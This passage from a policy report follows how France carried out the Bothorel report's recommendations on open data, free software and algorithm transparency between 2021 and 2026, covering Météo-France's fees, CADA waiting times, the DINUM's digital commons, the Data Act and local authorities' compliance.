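It also wanted the new portal, code.gouv.fr, to be a public "forge", a site where administrations store their code and develop it together. A list of links alone would leave much of the state's code on platforms such as GitHub. DINUM's September note described code.gouv.fr as a site for cataloguing the code that administrations publish, which is much closer to a list of links.

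April had called public procurement a possible blind spot of Bothorel's report. The mission acknowledged that procurement rules could be ill-suited to free software, but recommended no change. April's proposal to give free software priority had received the most support of any in the public consultation. Castex asked ministers to make more use of free software but gave them no rule for choosing it.

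Fermigier made the same point for the CNLL on 1 June, in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Stéfane Fermigier* (2021). The 2016 act already encouraged administrations to use free software, but he had seen no concrete effect. He cited as a model a 2006 defence ministry directive that favoured free software whenever its cost, risk and effectiveness were comparable to those of the alternatives. The CNLL has a commercial interest in such a rule because it represents nearly 300 companies, and in its own survey 80% of firms in the sector had public-sector customers.

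Fermigier welcomed the free software office, which the CNLL had wanted since 2016, but said three people could not cover the whole French administration. He doubted that an office attached only to Montchalin's ministry could help the industry grow, and wanted the economy ministry to take part. Latombe asked how Parliament would know whether the office had failed. Fermigier suggested looking at the catalogues it produced and the number of people it brought together, but he did not know what targets the government had set.

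Montchalin had answered part of this in a letter, which Fermigier read out. She wanted the office to support French and European open-source companies, notably by giving more weight to source code transparency in public purchasing. Fermigier found this relatively new because it went beyond sharing code among administrations. He also said her ministry had listened to the sector fairly attentively in recent months. However, she did not concede on the office's place in government. The unit that would run her free software plan, described in DINUM's *Action plan for Free Software and Digital Commons*, was part of Etalab.

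## What was carried out from 2022 to 2026

Castex and Montchalin left their posts in May 2022, so their successors were responsible for carrying out much of the 2021 circular. Its order to end reuse fees by 2023 is the one whose results are easiest to follow.

### Reuse fees

The mapping agency IGN acted first. Its *Des données et logiciels ouverts au service de la Nation* (2024) dates the opening of most of its data to 2021. The change took effect on 1 January that year, nine days after Bothorel's report came out and almost four months before the circular, so the circular can't have prompted it and the report is very unlikely to have. The Cour des comptes had told IGN and Météo-France in early 2020 to stop selling their data.

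The link is clearer at the weather service, Météo-France. On 1 January 2024 it ended its fees on 38 datasets, including real-time observations, climate records and radar data, and told its staff it was following the circular. EU rules on "high-value datasets" would have required it to open this kind of data by June 2024 anyway, so the circular gave users access about five months earlier.

A Senate report of September 2021 estimated that making Météo-France's data free would cost it about €1.6 million a year in lost fees and up to €1.4 million in extra technical spending. The report recommended that the state cover at least part of this, and the government later granted Météo-France four extra posts for the work. The indirect cost could be higher, because free data might help competitors undercut Météo-France's commercial services, which earned €29.5 million in 2020.

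Some users found the opening of the data incomplete. Nicolas Baldeck, who founded the site Météo-Parapente, had asked for simulations of soil moisture, which help predict droughts and fires. Météo-France answered that they were for internal use only, a status that Baldeck said does not exist in law. Météo-France also kept a paid "premium" service, which guaranteed that data would be available and up to date. The fee covers delivery rather than reuse, but the vice-president of the association Infoclimat objected that customers were paying to avoid the defects of the free service.

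It is less clear what became of the fees of the naval hydrographic service, which had earned the most from selling data.

### The CADA

The CADA never received the power to penalise administrations that withhold documents. It did become much faster, at least for a time. The average wait for an opinion fell from 176 days in 2019 to 51 in 2022, then rose again, according to the Gouvernement français' *Rapport annuel de performances* for 2025:

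| Year | Requests received | Opinions and advice issued | Average wait (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8,417 | 7,842 | 82 |
| 2022 | 10,474 | 8,526 | 51 |
| 2023 | 10,389 | 7,890 | 52 |
| 2024 | 11,364 | 8,216 | 66 |
| 2025 | 13,527 | 10,014 | 78 |

The wait in 2025 was less than half as long as in 2019, but well above the 55-day target and the one-month legal limit. The French government attributes the earlier improvement to better internal procedures and new rules for handling requests that arrive in series, and does not mention Bothorel's report.

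The CADA now struggles with the volume of requests, which has doubled since 2020. The equivalent of seven full-time drafters handled them in 2025. Bothorel and colleagues had wanted the CADA to receive fewer simple cases, but it has received more. Some of the growth comes from requests it must reject as inadmissible, which rose from 638 in 2021 to 2,676 in 2025.

### Free software and the DINUM

The free software office was created as a mission within the DINUM, and the code.gouv.fr catalogue went online in November 2021. Between 2020 and 2026, the DINUM's main reason for supporting free software shifted from transparency and sharing code between administrations to depending less on foreign suppliers.

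The Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de Mme Stéphanie Schaer* (2026) records a hearing on 14 April before a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. Schaer, then director of the DINUM, had 250 staff and a budget of about €55 million. She spoke at length about "digital commons", meaning open-source programs that a community maintains together. The DINUM runs several for civil servants, including the messaging service Tchap, which has more than 400,000 regular users, and the videoconferencing tool Visio. It built a shared text editor, Docs, with Germany. At the end of 2025, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and Luxembourg founded a European consortium to develop such tools.

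The DINUM's work on office software goes well beyond the office of three or four people that Bothorel and colleagues had proposed. The DINUM releases its contributions under permissive licences, so others can reuse the code and companies can build products on it. But citizens can learn little from office software about how the state makes decisions. Most of the code that would show them this belongs to the ministries.

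The DINUM's control over the ministries has become more selective. It gives about twenty opinions a year on large digital projects, but the threshold for consulting it has risen from €9 million to €15 million. It now also reviews purchases of online software above €2 million a year. In 2021 it had planned to check whether the ministries followed its rules on data and code when it reviewed large digital projects. Schaer listed rules on cloud hosting, procurement and project management among those applied in these reviews, but did not mention the opening of data or code.

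The free software groups got part of what they asked for on procurement. In a circular of 5 February 2026, the Prime Minister told administrations to use existing solutions before commissioning new ones, and to choose by performance, digital sovereignty and security. Existing solutions can be digital commons or commercial products, so free software has no priority over proprietary software. The DINUM also had to compile a catalogue of digital commons, which Schaer expected to publish that summer. Some software companies complained that the DINUM was competing with them. Schaer replied that the only DINUM tools ministries had to use were those for messaging, videoconferencing and file transfer, and that they could buy the rest on the market.

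Bothorel's proposal for a full-time chief data administrator was not carried out. Schaer still held the role alongside her main job, as her predecessor had. Etalab survived as a department of the DINUM, but it now does a good deal of work on AI. Its budget line for making use of data came to €2.3 million in 2025, €0.4 million more than planned. The French government attributes the overspend mainly to the computing needs of generative AI and to an AI assistant for civil servants that the Prime Minister had ordered.

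A further reorganisation was under way by October 2026. Walter Arnaud, Schaer's successor, was also preparing to create a new body called Ariane. The DINUM's *Dix ans après, quels défis pour …*, an account of a conference held that month, links the plan to AI, quantum computing, technological dependence and the coherence of the state's digital infrastructure, but not to open data.

### Public algorithms

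The same parliamentary inquiry had heard Soizic Pénicaud on 17 March. She had worked at the DINUM and in November 2024 co-founded the Observatoire des algorithmes publics, an unfunded voluntary association that collects information on the algorithms French administrations use. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de Mme Soizic Pénicaud* (2026), she described transparency as patchy, ten years after the Digital Republic Act gave France a pioneering legal framework.

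Pénicaud's main evidence was the association's inventory. Seventy volunteers contributed to the 2025 edition, which listed 120 systems but had budget figures for only 14, mostly found in audit reports and funding applications. The association does not claim that the inventory is complete, so it can't show what share of public algorithms remains hidden. As a rough comparison, the Dutch inventory lists 1,384 systems, though Pénicaud pointed out that it had not prevented a recent scandal there over a predictive system.

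She also warned that the focus on generative AI drew attention away from simpler programs with larger effects. The family benefits fund, the CNAF, uses risk scores to decide which claimants to check. It calculates them with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that is much easier to explain than a language model.

Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, recalled that the administration had declined to publish the algorithm of Parcoursup, the university admissions platform. The CADA favoured publication, but a court sided with the administration because of the risk from security flaws. The dispute presumably concerned the parts that the state had not already put online. April had wanted to repeal this security exemption. Pénicaud cited the British approach of fixing the flaws and publishing anyway.

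She told the inquiry that the law provides no penalty for administrations that ignore the rules on algorithms, and suggested giving the CADA more resources and powers. Bothorel and colleagues had asked for much the same in 2020. She did see progress in the growing number of departments drawing up inventories of their own systems. The DINUM had required ministries to do this in September 2021, but internal inventories do not inform the public.

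The inquiry got no answer from the DINUM on any of this. When Schaer appeared four weeks later, members asked her about Microsoft, cloud hosting and procurement, and the transparency of public algorithms did not come up.

### Sharing data within the state

Parliament extended data sharing between administrations in the law of 21 February 2022 on local government and administrative simplification, known as 3DS. Administrations could already exchange data to process a person's application. The law also lets them exchange data to find out whether someone is entitled to a benefit, inform that person and, where possible, grant it without an application. They may not use this data to detect or punish fraud. The law is close to what Nadi Bou Hanna, Schaer's predecessor, had called for in January 2021.

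The law permits administrations to exchange data, but each exchange still needs a technical connection between two computer systems. The DINUM adds these connections gradually. Those added in 2025 covered vehicle registration, parents' contributions to childcare, student grants and high-level athlete status. The state has so far acted on only part of Bothorel's complaint about data sharing.

The file-matching code for statistics, which did not yet work in 2020, is now in use. By 2023 INSEE was running a service that produces it from a person's social security number, or from their name, date of birth and place of birth. This carried out recommendation 29, at least for official statistics.

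Bothorel and colleagues wanted a sandbox in which the CNIL could depart from existing rules. The CNIL opened a sandbox in 2021, first for health projects and later for education and for AI in public services. It gives the selected projects legal and technical advice, but they still have to comply with the GDPR.

EU law has since come closer to the original idea. The AI Act of 2024 allows developers in an official AI sandbox to reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the system serves a substantial public interest in a field such as health or the environment. Developers must follow strict safeguards and delete the data when their participation ends. Bothorel and colleagues also wanted developers to be able to keep data for longer, so the Act meets only half of their request.

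### General-interest data

The mission to prepare the role of mediator for general-interest data was due to report by December 2021. The next parliamentary work on the subject, eighteen months later, was Sala's (2023) *Rapport d'information sur l'accès aux données privées*, which examined for the Assemblée nationale's finance committee whether INSEE should have more access to companies' data. None of its ten recommendations mentions a mediator.

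INSEE had continued to make agreements with companies since the pandemic, as Bothorel and colleagues had advised. Sala considered the partnership with the bank La Banque Postale a success. Partnerships with mobile phone operators were promising but had run into disagreements. All of these agreements depended on companies being willing, and Sala thought the law too unclear to rely on.

Sala proposed a tougher remedy than Bothorel had, with a broad legal definition of general-interest data, a power of requisition under certain conditions, and penalties for companies that systematically refuse access without good reason. In Sala's view, two and a half years of voluntary agreements had not settled the question.

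EU law then supplied some of the missing rules. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires companies to give public bodies data in cases of "exceptional need". The clearest case is a public emergency, such as a pandemic, when a public body can't get the data in time by other means. Outside emergencies, it may request only non-personal data, and only for a specific task the law assigns to it, such as producing official statistics. It must first have tried every other way of getting the data, including buying it. Small companies are exempt from non-emergency requests.

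The Data Act superseded recommendation 34, which had asked for clearer rules on requisitioning data. Public bodies could use it to get data in a repeat of the 2020 lockdown, but it is much less useful for routine statistics, because a statistical office must show each time that it cannot get the data any other way. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting compulsory requests to public emergencies, which would rule them out for routine statistics.

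### Local authorities

Local government was the weakest point in 2020, when about 11% of the authorities with a duty to publish open data did so. In 2023 Stanislas Guerini, then minister for public transformation, commissioned a separate review. *Rapport de la mission Data et territoires* (Hennion, Altounian and Monthubert, 2023) put the rate at 16%. At that pace, most authorities would still be in breach of the 2016 act decades after Parliament passed it.

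Hennion and colleagues did not think the figure fully described the situation. The local officials they met had mostly accepted that data were useful and wanted to know how to obtain them. The director of one group of communes with 20,000 inhabitants had counted 500 kinds of data needed to run it, many of them from the state or other authorities. Data that could not be published were the hardest to obtain, even when the purpose was legitimate and privacy was protected.

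Relations with the state were also one-sided. Ministries and their local offices asked local authorities for large amounts of data, often without coordinating with one another or explaining why they needed it. Castex had ordered each regional prefect to have an adviser on data. Two years later, Hennion and colleagues recommended "reaffirming" the advisers' role and involving the DINUM in their network, which suggests that the order had little effect.

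Several of their 22 recommendations deal with practical obstacles that Bothorel's report covered only briefly. One is for the state to press software suppliers, because a town hall can't publish data that it can't extract from its own programs. Another is to choose which data to open first according to local demand. They also wanted disputes over access settled faster, with help from the CADA and the DINUM.

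The most recent survey, of 292 local bodies, measures activity rather than compliance. *Data, IA et cybersécurité au service d'un numérique de confiance* (Banque des Territoires, 2025) reports that 74% had started at least one data project in the previous two years, up from 40% in 2022. Among communes, the share rose from 18% to 57%. Bodies that care about data are probably more likely to respond, so these shares may be too high, but the rise is large.

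Local authorities were doing more with data, but this did not lead to more openness, and many were using it for their own work. The share that named better information and transparency for citizens among their top three aims fell from 59% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. Far more (83%) wanted to improve the quality of services.

### The DINUM's stocktaking of October 2026

On 7 October 2026, the tenth anniversary of the Digital Republic Act, the DINUM brought together officials, researchers, companies and associations to review the decade. It concluded that the state's main task had shifted from publishing more data to knowing better which data it held, improving their quality and documentation, keeping them up to date and making them easier to reuse.

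The figures for data.gouv.fr give this some support. The French government counts more than 10,000 new datasets in 2025, compared with 4,362 in 2019. It also counts 315 million downloads, but only about 540 new reuses. The true number of reuses must be higher, since many people never report what they do with the data, but the gap is wide. The portal now also displays restricted data separately, which helps administrations and researchers find files they would have to request.

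France came first in the European open data ranking for the fifth year running, with a score of 100%. That score is hard to reconcile with the fact that 16% of local authorities met their legal duty in 2023, or with the DINUM's view that the state must get to know its data better.

Valérie Peugeot, who had helped prepare the 2016 act, told the conference that openness by default had given the administration a data culture, but she considered some resources underused, particularly general-interest data. She also recalled that in 2016 people associated digital technology with participation and emancipation, whereas ten years later they worried more about cybersecurity and dependence on foreign technology.

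Those worries can also serve as reasons not to publish, as the Parcoursup case shows. The 2021 Senate report had already warned that if the code of Météo-France's forecasting models became public, large companies or foreign powers with more computing capacity could exploit it.

Critics such as Pénicaud argue that the state has not published enough to move on to other priorities. She told the inquiry that the most critical systems were often the least documented, and that the administration could open many algorithms without any major problem but was reluctant for cultural reasons. She wanted the state to consider requiring software suppliers to hand over their source code, and to start by publishing the code of the systems it develops itself, which it could do without waiting for the software industry.
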